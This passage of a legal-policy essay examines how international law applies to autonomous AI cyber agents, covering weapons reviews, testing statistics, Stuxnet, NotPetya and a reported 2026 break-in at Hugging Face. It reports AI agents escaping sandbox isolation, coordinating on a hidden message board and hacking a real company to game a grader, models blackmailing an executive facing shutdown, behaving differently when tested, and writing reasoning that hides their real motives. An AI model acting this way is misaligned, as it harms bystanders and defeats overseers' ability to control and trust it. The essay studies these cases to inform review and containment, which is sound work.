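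Stroppa is more sceptical. Most states reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and judge gravity by scale and effects, although the United States applies it to any unlawful use of force. States also disagree about whether an operation that does severe economic damage without hurting anyone counts as an armed attack. Stroppa argues that scale and effects are qualitative, so nobody can encode them in a program, and that current software lacks the situational awareness to assess them.

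The argument about encoding is weaker now than it was in 2023, because an agent built on a language model can read a diplomatic cable or a hospital's report as well as a traffic log, and nobody has to turn the word "grave" into a number first. That does not show that its judgements would be good. It may also lack the facts, because nobody knows in the first seconds of a power cut how many people will die. Even if it judged the situation correctly, a government might reasonably refuse to let it decide whether to start a war.

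If Chaos mistakes a serious intrusion for an armed attack and responds with force, its own state violates the ban on force and may give the other side a right of self-defence. The escalation that Haataja fears could then happen at machine speed. If B had a similar system, it might answer A's response before officials in either country had read the first alert.

Haataja's example of anticipatory self-defence, in which a state uses force before an expected attack, also exposes a weakness in Margulies's proposal. At a time of tension with B, Chaos discovers malicious software in A's networks that would let B shut down the power grid or open the floodgates of dams. A could delete the software, so force would be hard to justify, but an automatic system might conclude that an attack was imminent. Yet Margulies would require a careful state to plant software capable of an attack in a rival's networks,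 where feasible. He defends espionage as a public good when it only copies data, because it helps states respond accurately. Software that can also attack goes beyond espionage, and the state that finds it cannot tell that its owner means well.

### What the critics would still allow

Neither Haataja nor Stroppa wants states to give up automatic defence. Haataja finds nothing in these rules that stops a state from using autonomous software whose effects remain within its own territory or jurisdiction. A's software may block the intruder, repair the tax authority's machines and defend A's own ships and drones, even when they are off another country's coast. Few states would object if it also traced the intrusion back to B only to collect intelligence. Where the software may have effects abroad, Haataja recommends testing it rigorously, setting a date for it to erase itself, and limiting where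 it can spread.

Stroppa would allow autonomous retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, because A would not have to prove that B broke the law or weigh its response against an injury. The software could block communications from B, slow the intruder's operations, observe them through a honey pot, or send a warning to the people responsible. These measures might not save the tax returns, but they might give the duty officer a few more minutes.

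She also suggests that software could respond to an intrusion by gaining access to the adversary's network and stopping there, leaving people to decide what to do next. This would give A some of the speed Margulies wants without an automatic strike. It is riskier than her other options, because entering the network might damage it, and a state that regards any unauthorised entry as a violation of sovereignty would consider the entry itself unlawful.

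## How much understanding is enough, and whether testing can supply it

On all four views, someone needs grounds for trusting the software before launch. Much of this trust will have to come from testing, but tests only show how the software behaved on the test networks. Reviewers have to judge how it will behave on other networks, which may require knowing why it behaved as it did in the tests.

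### Predictability and explainability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability. An AI system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can make sense of why it behaves as it does. Many lawyers use "explainability" to mean much the same as understandability.

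A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as well in use as it did in tests. A commander also needs to anticipate what it will do on a particular mission, which depends on the surroundings as well as the software. Holland Michel lists factors such as the system's training data, how long it will run, and how many other systems it will encounter. An agent could be predictable on a small, otherwise unused network and unpredictable on a large one full of other automated programs. How well people understand the agent also varies, since its developer may be able to follow a log that a duty officer can't.

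A system can have one of these qualities without the other. State A's fuel-depot agent kept to its address list in every test, although nobody could say what in the model caused this. A ten-line program that copies itself to every machine it can reach is easy to explain, but its makers may be unable to predict which machines it will reach.

Predictability matters more directly under the law of armed conflict, because proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects. Alec Tattersall, who serves in the Australian air force, and Damian Copeland say in Liivoja and Väljataga's book that explaining how an algorithm reached its result is not a legal requirement, though it may improve accountability and trust. Wood (2024) notes that the ICRC and the Pentagon both treat explainability as a key factor in the responsible use of military AI. The campaign group Article 36 goes further in *'Explicability'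 as a way to secure accountability*, proposing a legal requirement that would rule out some kinds of system altogether. The proposal suggests that existing law does not already contain such a requirement.

Still, an explanation can show whether a prediction is sound. The medical program in Margulies's example, which misjudged pneumonia patients with asthma, would have scored well against the hospital's records, and more tests on the same records would only have reinforced the mistake. Someone who could read the program's rule might have asked why asthma seemed to help.

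Reviewers may therefore need to know something about why a system performs well, even though no rule requires an explanation for its own sake. They need this most when they plan to use the system in conditions the tests did not cover.

### A legal review in nine parts

Suppose State A now wants to use its agent in 200 operations against fuel depots in State B, and sends the agent for legal review. Tattersall and Copeland suggest a nine-part structure for a thorough review, though States may organise their reviews as they like.

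| Part of the review | What A's reviewers would have to settle |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and performance | how the agent enters a network, chooses a command and stops |
| 2. Normal or expected use | what A will use it for, and on what sort of network |
| 3. Whether the duty of review applies | whether A regards it as a new weapon, means or method of warfare |
| 4. Specific law | whether any treaty bans or restricts this kind of software |
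| 5. General law | whether A can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects |
| 6. Other international law | whether it will cross neutral states or leave code on other people's machines |
| 7. Public interest and the Martens Clause | whether its use would offend the public conscience, or may soon become illegal |
| 8. Domestic law | whether A's own law allows its military to have it |
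| 9. Conclusion | whether to approve it, approve it on conditions or refuse |

Some of these parts would be short. For example, Tattersall and Copeland found no treaty that specifically prohibits autonomous cyber capabilities. Most of the work is deciding what the agent's expected use is and whether it can follow the general law in that use.

The treaty's phrase "in some or all circumstances", read literally, would require reviewers to consider every possible use. States that conduct reviews generally consider only the weapon's normal or expected use. Tattersall and Copeland warn that autonomy may make this use harder to define. They also observe that states usually build a cyber tool for a single task, which limits what reviewers have to examine. A general-purpose agent has no such built-in limit, so A has to write one.

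A's description of the expected use determines what its testers must do. If the description is "disabling pumps at military fuel depots", they might test the agent only on isolated depots. If A adds "including depots on shared commercial servers", they must also test it on shared servers, or A's lawyers must restrict its use to isolated networks. A review that considered only isolated depots would not have covered the first attack, which cut off a city's water.

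Reviewers also have to identify what does the damage. With a knife, they can look at the blade, but A's agent may write its own tools during the operation. Tattersall and Copeland think a review is still possible, since reviewers can concentrate on the predictable effect, provided no rule forbids the way the agent brings it about. This is sensible for the pumps, but stopping them is only part of the effect, and reviewers who do not know how the agent will do it may have trouble predicting what else will stop.

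In an ordinary weapons review, reviewers presume that soldiers will use the weapon lawfully and leave questions such as proportionality to the commander of each attack. Tattersall and Copeland drop this presumption for software that carries out part of the targeting. They would add a "use" review to test whether the software correctly applies the targeting rules relevant to its expected use.

This requires someone to turn legal standards into numbers. A might require the agent to be 98 or 99 per cent certain that an object is a military objective before it acts. The law does not specify the figure, and Tattersall and Copeland expect states to set it above the legal minimum at first, partly to manage risk. They cite an American defence advisory board, which reported in 2005 that conventional munitions typically work 95 to 99 per cent of the time. That figure is a poor guide for A's agent because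 it measures whether munitions go off as intended, while the greater danger with the agent is that it runs without fault but acts on the wrong server.

### Finding bad reasons behind good results

In a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, written before his work on preconditions, Lewis listed sixteen things that reviewers of military AI might examine. He added that listing something did not mean the law required reviewers to consider it. Four of the sixteen concern the role of people, such as keeping legal value judgements for humans. Another four concern controlling the system, for example by monitoring it and setting thresholds for switching it off. The other eight are more useful here because they concern how the system reaches its results and whether anyone can find that out.

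One question is whether the software uses proxies for legally relevant facts. For example, A's agent might treat a brand of control software as a sign that a depot is military. Reviewers could check for this by installing the same brand at a civilian depot in the test network and seeing whether the agent attacks it.

Lewis also warns against "normative inversion", in which software in effect reverses the presumption of civilian status and attacks everything it does not recognise as protected. Such an agent would get a perfect score on a test network where every machine is military, and would make its first mistake on a real network.

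Dependencies matter for a similar reason. A change to one component may disrupt another even if each passes its own tests. Reviewers should also consider how far the software may improvise. If a defender blocks the agent's usual route into the depot, the agent may devise an untested one.

Finally, Lewis asks whether people could later reconstruct the operation well enough for a court to examine it, including the inputs, the outputs and who adopted each component. A could make this easier by having the agent send back a record of each command. It would have to decide this before launch, and might not want to, since the traffic could reveal the agent.

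Tests can reveal some of the reasons for an agent's behaviour even if nobody can interpret the model. To do this, testers have to change one legally important fact at a time and see whether the agent responds. This tells them more than running the agent repeatedly on the same network, but they can only vary the facts they think of.

### What 300 clean runs would show

A's testers run the agent 300 times on simulated depots, counting any damage to a civilian system as a violation. The agent commits no violations. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another, a simple calculation shows how high the agent's violation rate could still be.

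If the system's true violation rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 runs in a row without a violation would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. The 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean runs, here 3/300, gives a good approximation of this bound.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero or one in ten thousand. But the test does not exclude a rate close to 1 per cent, and A plans 200 operations. At 1 per cent, the chance that all 200 are clean is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A would then have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one violation, and should expect two on average.

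A could ask for better evidence. To be equally confident that the chance of any violation in 200 operations was no more than 5 per cent, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 3,900, and roughly 11,700 clean runs to support it. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the AI Security Institute's hardest network, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 11,700 about $2 million. A military could easily afford either, but it would be much harder to build thousands of realistic networks that differ from one another in the ways that real ones do.

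The law does not specify which of these figures is good enough. Commanders must judge each attack separately. A 1 per cent risk of damaging a civilian backup server might be acceptable in an attack that grounded a fighter squadron, while the same risk of disabling a hospital's ventilators might not be. But a reviewer is approving a whole series of attacks, so it makes sense to consider how many mistakes they are likely to produce.

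In his Lieber Institute essay, Boothby suggests that states decide how trustworthy AI must be for each use, depending on how bad a mistake would be. For most uses of force, he thinks the system would have to score high or very high. For decisions to go to war or to use nuclear weapons, he suggests it might need ten out of ten. No amount of testing could establish a perfect score, because a system could pass a million tests and still have a small rate of failure.

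Only one paper has tried to quantify how much understanding is enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores human control over a cyber weapon from 0 to 1. Understanding and prediction each make up a quarter of the score, and the ability to override the weapon makes up 30 per cent. The time available to intervene and the ability to audit share the remaining 20 per cent. A state gets full marks for prediction if it can list all the possible targets in advance, and none if it cannot tell how the weapon will choose them. Stuxnet scores 0.44 overall, below the threshold of 0.875 that applies if the target most likely to be civilian has an 85 per cent chance of being so.

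The scoring guide is a useful checklist, but its threshold does not match the law. If A thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that a target is civilian, the rule on doubt forbids the attack, however well A understands its software. Nayak and colleagues describe their weights and scores as illustrative, and say that no court has adopted the ratio of military advantage to civilian harm that the threshold depends on.

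### When the real network is not the test network

Even the 1 per cent bound applies only to networks like those in the test. Suppose none of the simulated depots shared a server with anyone else, while one in twenty of B's real depots does. The agent still chooses the command with the widest reach. This is harmless on an isolated depot, so the agent passes all 300 tests, but on a shared server it cuts off the other customers every time. The true failure rate in B is then 5 per cent, and A should expect about ten violations in 200 operations. Another 10,000 runs on the same simulated depots would not have revealed this.

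Tattersall and Copeland try to narrow the gap by testing in five stages. Reviewers first examine the training data and the parts of the code that deal with legal rules. They then run the software on a copy of the target device, and after that on a cyber range, where they can add other machines and see how the software reacts. If the target is important enough, they build a scale model that includes physical equipment such as pumps. The last stage is a test in a live environment with uncontrolled conditions. Software that fails at any stage may have to be reprogrammed or retrained.

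The live stage would be the most realistic test, but testers would probably have to remove the part of the operation that does the damage, which is the part that matters most to civilians. They could watch A's agent move through a working network, but they couldn't see how burning out the pumps would affect customers.

Boothby would require testers to reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. He also wants them to list everything that could make it go wrong, including bias, hacking, deception by the AI and a misunderstanding of its instructions. Nobody is likely to produce such a list for an agent that devises its own methods. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, are more realistic. They say that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it might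 meet in a complex environment, and that differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use are among the most common sources of trouble.

AI agents are also difficult to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both spotted tests more easily in records of agents at work than in ordinary chats, which is a problem for anyone who tests agents on simulated networks.

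Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was also having an affair. In one version, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

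This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else in a run might have led the model both to suspect a test and to behave well. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies. Still, the result is a reason for caution about A's 300 runs. If the agent was careful because the simulated depot had no real users and suspiciously tidy logs, its record is weak evidence of what it will do in B. Making the range more realistic and comparing the agent's behaviour on obvious and well-disguised tests would both help.

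### What an explanation gives the operator

If tests may mislead, A's officers might want explanations of the agent's decisions while they are using it. Some explanation methods rank the inputs that most influenced a decision. If a defensive agent proposes cutting off a server, the ranking might put traffic volume first and time of day second. This can expose an absurd reason, but when the reasons look sensible, the officer still has to work out whether they justify the decision.

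An agent built on a language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language. This is easier to follow, but the written reasoning may not be what determined the agent's choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 model in 39 per cent.

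The same thing could happen in network defence, although that work is very different from answering exam questions. Suppose A's defensive agent recommends blocking a server and writes that the server's traffic matches a known attack, when the agent reacted mainly to the server's foreign address. The officer checks the traffic, finds a rough match, and approves the block. The explanation has made a bad decision look well founded, which is arguably worse than giving the officer no explanation.

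An officer would often get more from facts that somebody can check independently, such as the list of the server's other customers in the depot attack. Boothby adds that the system should reliably alert its operator when it is not working as designed, and he wants testers to check that it does. He expects explainability to improve, though he says it is unclear how much it has improved so far.

### When an update calls for a new review

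States normally review a weapon when they first study, develop or acquire it. They have to review it again if they substantially modify it or take on a treaty obligation that might make it illegal. Retraining a model can be harder to notice than fitting a new barrel to a gun, because the model may keep the same name and interface but behave differently in a handful of situations.

Tattersall and Copeland say that whether a changed agent needs another review depends on what has changed. If A changes which flaw its agent exploits to get in, but the agent still has the same effect on the same network, A may not have to treat it as new. If A changes how the agent spreads, what it damages or which target it attacks, the agent needs further review. Software that goes on learning could alter its own behaviour at any time, so they say states should keep monitoring it and review it again after any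 non-trivial change.

They leave open whether a state should look for changes in the software's structure or in its results. For AI, results seem the better guide, because retraining can alter a vast number of internal values without revealing which ones matter. The state could rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and order a full review if the agent's behaviour had changed.

Retraining also weakens the statistical case, because the 300 clean runs are evidence about the version A tested. If A corrects a fault and releases a new version, it cannot simply add the old runs to the new ones, since the correction may have changed something else. If the supplier updates its model every few months, A would have to keep repeating its tests or refuse the updates. If it refuses them, it may be left with flaws that B's hackers have learned to exploit.

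Tattersall and Copeland recommend that the review's conclusion set out what would trigger another review, when it should happen and who has the authority to conduct it. The more recent *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with reviewing cyber weapons to decide when a learning AI system needs another review, because both change after a state acquires them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, considers who must conduct a review, when they must do so and what it must cover.

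### What states disclose, and what contracts could secure

Outsiders can rarely tell whether any of this happens. In 2021, Tattersall and Copeland found that the United States was the only country not party to Additional Protocol I that had indicated it would review cyber capabilities. The Pentagon's manual covers only those that are weapons or parts of weapons. Israel reviews weapons, but Tattersall and Copeland could not establish whether its reviews include cyber tools. Nayak and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no state had publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

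States may have conducted such reviews in secret. Article 36 does not require them to publish anything, and they have good reason not to, because describing how a cyber tool gets into a system would help adversaries block it. Even a published review would not settle whether a weapon is lawful, because according to the drafting records that Lewis cites, a state's own finding does not bind anyone else.

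Nayak and colleagues propose that each review panel include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in the law of armed conflict. They also propose that the state deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the system being ready for use. Few governments would hand over details of a working attack, and they might already have used it before the 90 days were up. They might more readily accept depositing a short summary of the expected use, the number and type of test networks, the violations found and the conditions of approval, without naming a target or a technique. General promises of transparency would achieve less because, as *Through a Glass, Darkly* points out, people use the word to mean several things, from explainability to reliability.

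Even the state's own reviewers sometimes cannot get the evidence. If A buys its model from a company, the company may refuse to reveal the code or the training data. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that a state in this position either rely on the software's observed effects, perhaps demanding stronger statistical evidence, or ask the developer for assurances. Such assurances are of little use to A if it cannot check them.

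Recent proposals would deal with this in the contract, before A has paid. Maria Tolppa, a researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre, introduces them in the Lieber Institute's CyCon series. She wants procurement to preserve access to test evidence, known limitations and update histories, and to the documents needed to audit, correct, suspend or withdraw a system. Anke Allenhöfer, whose conference paper Tolppa summarises, sees procurement as the point where a state can turn its legal duties into technical standards for a supplier. A contract might require the supplier to report failed tests as well as successful ones, to warn A before each update, and to keep the previous version available while A tests the new one.

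A contract with a company cannot give A all the assurance it needs, because A will not want to tell the company which of B's networks it plans to attack. The company can therefore vouch for its model only on networks in general. A would have to run the final tests itself, on the best copy of the real network that its intelligence services can supply.

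## Whether effects can be foreseen and contained

However accurate State A's copy of the depot's network is, it can't include every connected system, and the operation may affect systems outside it. The effects on people depend on who else relies on the depot's machines, as well as on how the agent behaves.

### Why effects go further than the software

According to the US National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, unlike those of a physical attack such as a bombing. The attacker therefore tends to need much more intelligence for a cyberattack than for a physical one.

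Effects are hard to foresee and contain partly because hosting companies divide one physical computer among many customers, each of whom sees what looks like a separate machine. If A's agent crashes the physical computer, every customer on it loses service. An intruder in one customer's machine often can't see the other customers, so A might have to break into the hosting system just to learn who they are.

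The people who run a network may also be unaware of some of its dependencies. A foreign ministry's mail server may carry the health ministry's mail because someone once set it up that way for convenience. An attacker could monitor the systems around its target for signs of trouble during the attack, but only those whose connections to the target it knows about.

How a failure spreads depends on how other systems react. Suppose a hospital's ordering system receives stock figures from a supplier. If the supplier's server goes dead, the hospital's software may report an error, and staff will phone the supplier. If the server keeps running but sends wrong figures, the hospital may keep ordering the wrong drugs. Damaging a computer can therefore do more harm than destroying it, which complicates the duty to choose the less harmful method of attack.

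Software that copies itself spreads to machines the attacker has never examined. It can do harm even without code meant to cause damage. The Morris worm of 1988 had no such code, but it copied itself so often that it overwhelmed many of the computers then on the internet.

### Stuxnet: a narrow payload that travelled widely

Stuxnet spread by itself, but its makers confined the physical damage. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a study for the security company Symantec, concluded that the worm was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the plant's operators. On each computer, the worm checked for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program such controllers, and then for equipment arranged like the centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant. If it found a match, it changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke.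 Elsewhere it could copy itself but did not alter the machinery.

The computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet worm had to get in on a removable device such as a memory stick and then work without further instructions. Its makers built in limits on its spread. An infected stick would pass the worm to only three computers, and all copies would stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

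These limits did not keep Stuxnet in Iran. By the end of September 2010 it had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to the Symantec figures in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections to attacks on five Iranian organisations. Even with a limit of three computers per USB stick, ten rounds of infection would produce 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new cases if every newly infected computer infected one more stick. The worm could also spread across office networks without a stick.

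The makers accepted more spread over time. The earliest known version travelled only inside Step 7 project files, which mostly pass between engineers who work on such controllers. Later versions also spread by exploiting flaws in Windows. Presumably the early version did not reach the intended machines often enough, so the makers gave up some containment to gain access.

Lawyers soon debated whether a state could lawfully use a worm like Stuxnet in a war, as *Cyber Attacks*, an article on proportionality and precautions, also records. Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) considered the worm a use of force but not necessarily a violation of the laws of war. The case for its legality relies on the payload. The attackers had identified particular equipment and made sure the worm would damage nothing else, as distinction requires. For proportionality, the expected harm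 to everyone else was the trouble of removing an unwanted program, which most lawyers would call inconvenience rather than damage.

This argument assumes that Natanz was a military objective, which Iran would dispute because it describes its nuclear programme as peaceful. It also assumes an armed conflict, but Stuxnet's makers used it in peacetime. Nearly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran would matter little in a proportionality assessment, but a state that treats any unauthorised entry as a violation of sovereignty could regard each infection on its territory as a violation.

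### NotPetya: a payload that damaged whatever it reached

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that many firms in Ukraine use to file their taxes, to send a worm to Ukrainian companies. The worm, called NotPetya, scrambled the contents of each computer it infected and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the files, even for victims who paid. It spread automatically between computers, regardless of who owned them, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows.

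NotPetya left Ukraine mainly through companies' private networks. Multinationals had usually connected their Ukrainian offices to their other branches, so the worm could spread from the Ukrainian tax software to their headquarters. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. FedEx put the cost to its European delivery business at about $400 million, and the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to American prosecutors. The worm also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

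In February 2018 Britain, the United States, Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand attributed NotPetya to Russia, which denies responsibility. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020.

If the law of armed conflict applied, as it arguably did given the fighting in eastern Ukraine, NotPetya was probably an indiscriminate attack. Its makers did not aim it at any military objective and had no means of limiting its effects. The security company ESET found that the corrupted version of M.E.Doc collected each customer's official registration number, so the attackers could apparently have chosen which companies to hit.

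Nobody outside the operation knows whether the people who launched NotPetya expected it to spread beyond Ukraine. But a competent planner, even one who had never thought about Maersk, would have realised that foreign companies with Ukrainian offices pay taxes there and might use the tax software that carried the worm, and that those offices are connected to company networks abroad. This kind of harm was therefore foreseeable, although no one could have listed the victims in advance.

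### The break-in at Hugging Face

Stuxnet and NotPetya carried out instructions that people had written. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability at the time, with many of its usual safeguards switched off, and the break-in was not part of a state operation.

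OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each given the exercise of exploiting one specified flaw in a piece of software. It intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Some of these exercises were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents overcame their isolation and communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

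METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the exercises were scored. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore resulted largely from the agents' mistaken belief about their own test, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing that beforehand as a risk to the company.

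The damage was serious but limited. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also used other people's machines and accounts, including an application belonging to a customer of a separate cloud company. If a state's agents behaved like this, they might pass through several neutral countries without anyone deciding that they should.

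OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed these actions, but people at the company had seen signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, responders found a serious compromise and took the service offline. The leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, and testing resumed on 7 July.

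Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI discovered that the intruder was probably its own software.

The evidence for what the agents did is stronger than the evidence for what OpenAI knew. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but it relied on error-prone AI agents to read most of them, so its counts are estimates. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, and METR did not check it. There is no obvious reason to doubt the account, since it reflects poorly on OpenAI.

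A state's agents would not be taking a test, so they would have no grader to fool. But a state that wanted its agents to attack would have to remove the safeguards that stop commercial models from hacking, and it might well give them difficult or impossible goals. OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A military that bought such a model because of its good record in ordinary use, and then removed those instructions and that software, would know little about how it would behave. The case does not seem to be isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

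### What made the difference

Four features help to explain why the effects of some software are easier to foresee.

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | particular equipment at Natanz | users of Ukrainian tax software | practice software, not Hugging Face |
| Fixed payload | yes, and inactive elsewhere | yes, but destructive everywhere | no, the agents chose what to do |
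| Limits on spread | three computers per stick and a stop date | none that kept it in Ukraine | isolation, which the agents overcame |
| Freedom to choose new means | none | none | wide |
| Known harm beyond the target | tens of thousands of infections to remove | over $10 billion in losses | intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere |

A fixed payload makes effects more predictable, but NotPetya shows that predictable effects can still be terrible. Stuxnet spread beyond Iran despite the limits built into it, but this did relatively little harm because its payload checked for a specific condition and did nothing on the wrong machines. A state that could have only one of these protections would usually do better with a reliable check that the software has reached the right target before it does damage than with a limit on where it spreads.

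Freedom to choose new means is the most troublesome feature because it can undo the other three. An agent with this freedom may decide that another company's server would help it reach the depot, write a new program to break into that server, and leave the program running. A knew the original target and tested the original tools, but it can infer little from either about this new operation.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

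A can restrict this freedom, but only some restrictions work regardless of what the agent does. Instructions to attack only military depots, spare safety systems or stop when in doubt work only if the agent complies. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. A few refused. One hesitated about harming a real company, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

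A can also set technical limits, such as withholding passwords or giving the agent no connection to networks it does not need. An agent built on a large model will usually run on A's own computers, so A can stop it by switching them off, although any programs it has already planted elsewhere may keep running. A could also encrypt the destructive code so that only technical details found on the target machine would unlock it. Gauss, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, protected part of its code in this way. This would work only if A's agent could not do the damage by other means, and an agent that can give a pump ordinary commands may not need special code to wreck it.

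An address list falls in between. A can send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks every address not on the list, whether or not the agent follows its instructions. But once the agent is inside a listed server in State B, it can use that server to reach others without passing through A's gateway. From then on, the list is only an instruction. In the original attack, the listed server itself controlled the city's water pumps, so the agent did not need to reach any other server to affect them.

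Technical limits can also fail. OpenAI had isolated its agents with software, and the agents found flaws in it. A limit is more dependable if the agent cannot reach what enforces it, such as a missing cable or a power switch in another building. If A has to rely on software, it should use several independent barriers, so that one flaw does not open all of them. OpenAI now says it is building its controls on this principle.

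### How much indirect harm a planner must foresee

The rule on proportionality covers civilian harm that "may be expected". Bobenrieth, writing for the Lieber Institute, takes this to mean that states must make a good-faith effort to foresee how lawful attacks will affect civilians. If software makes the forecast, her panel would also require the state to be confident that its information is accurate and that nobody has tampered with it.

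Good faith is probably not enough. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A planner who sincerely believed NotPetya would stay in Ukraine but had not asked how the victims' networks were connected would fail this test.

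The *Tallinn Manual* says that a planner must count the indirect effects he or she should expect, as well as damage to the target and its immediate surroundings. It does not say how far along a chain of effects the planner must look. If an operation stops a city's water pumps, illness from dirty water is an obvious result. It is less clear whether the planner must also consider that a factory might close for lack of water, that a clinic might then run out of the bandages the factory makes, and that patients might suffer.

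Part of the uncertainty is about what counts as harm. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2022) notes that the notion of an attack is still disputed. Someone who does not regard lost data or a stopped service as damage may leave most of NotPetya's consequences out of the calculation. On that view, the week without surgery systems in Pennsylvania would count only if patients could be expected to be injured or die.

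Weitz (2019), in *Updating the Law of Targeting for an Era of Cyberwarfare*, finds the present rules insufficient and proposes an explicit duty to consider knock-on effects when the target serves both soldiers and civilians. His proposal would mostly clarify what the *Tallinn* experts thought the law already required, which would still help a commander who has to decide when to stop investigating. Cordula Droege, an ICRC lawyer, had earlier suggested that stricter rules might prove necessary as long as people know so little about the effects of cyber warfare, and the NotPetya attack some years later strengthens her case.

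The word "expected" is also ambiguous when many things could go wrong. Suppose A's attack could affect 50 civilian systems, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of failing. No single failure is likely, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, and on average 1.5 systems will fail. A planner who counted only the failures that were individually probable would record no expected harm. Weighing every possible harm by its probability makes more sense, and is probably the only honest way to apply the rule to shared networks.

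Some consequences depend on what other people do later. Attackers who use a cyber weapon often leave a copy with the victim, who can study and reuse it. NotPetya used a Windows exploit that, by most accounts, hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. A proportionality assessment would not normally include crimes that others may commit with stolen code years later, but a careful state could still reduce the danger by telling software companies about the flaws its cyber weapons rely on once it no longer needs them.

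When an agent chooses its own means, A cannot assign a probability to every possible action, because it doesn't know what they all are, but it can still foresee the kinds of things that might happen. Since July 2026, any well-informed planner has had reason to expect that an agent might leave its assigned task and break into a bystander's computers. A would therefore have to include that possibility in its assessment, which requires some idea of how far the agent could get and what it could damage there. If A cannot put even a rough limit on this, it has no basis for judging the expected harm proportionate, and it should restrict the agent with barriers it can enforce or choose another way to ground the fighters.

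## Whether people can supervise at machine speed

Barriers stop only the kinds of harm that somebody planned for. For everything else, a state will usually want a person to watch the agent and stop it if necessary. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide whether the agent may go on, and intervene before the effect occurs.

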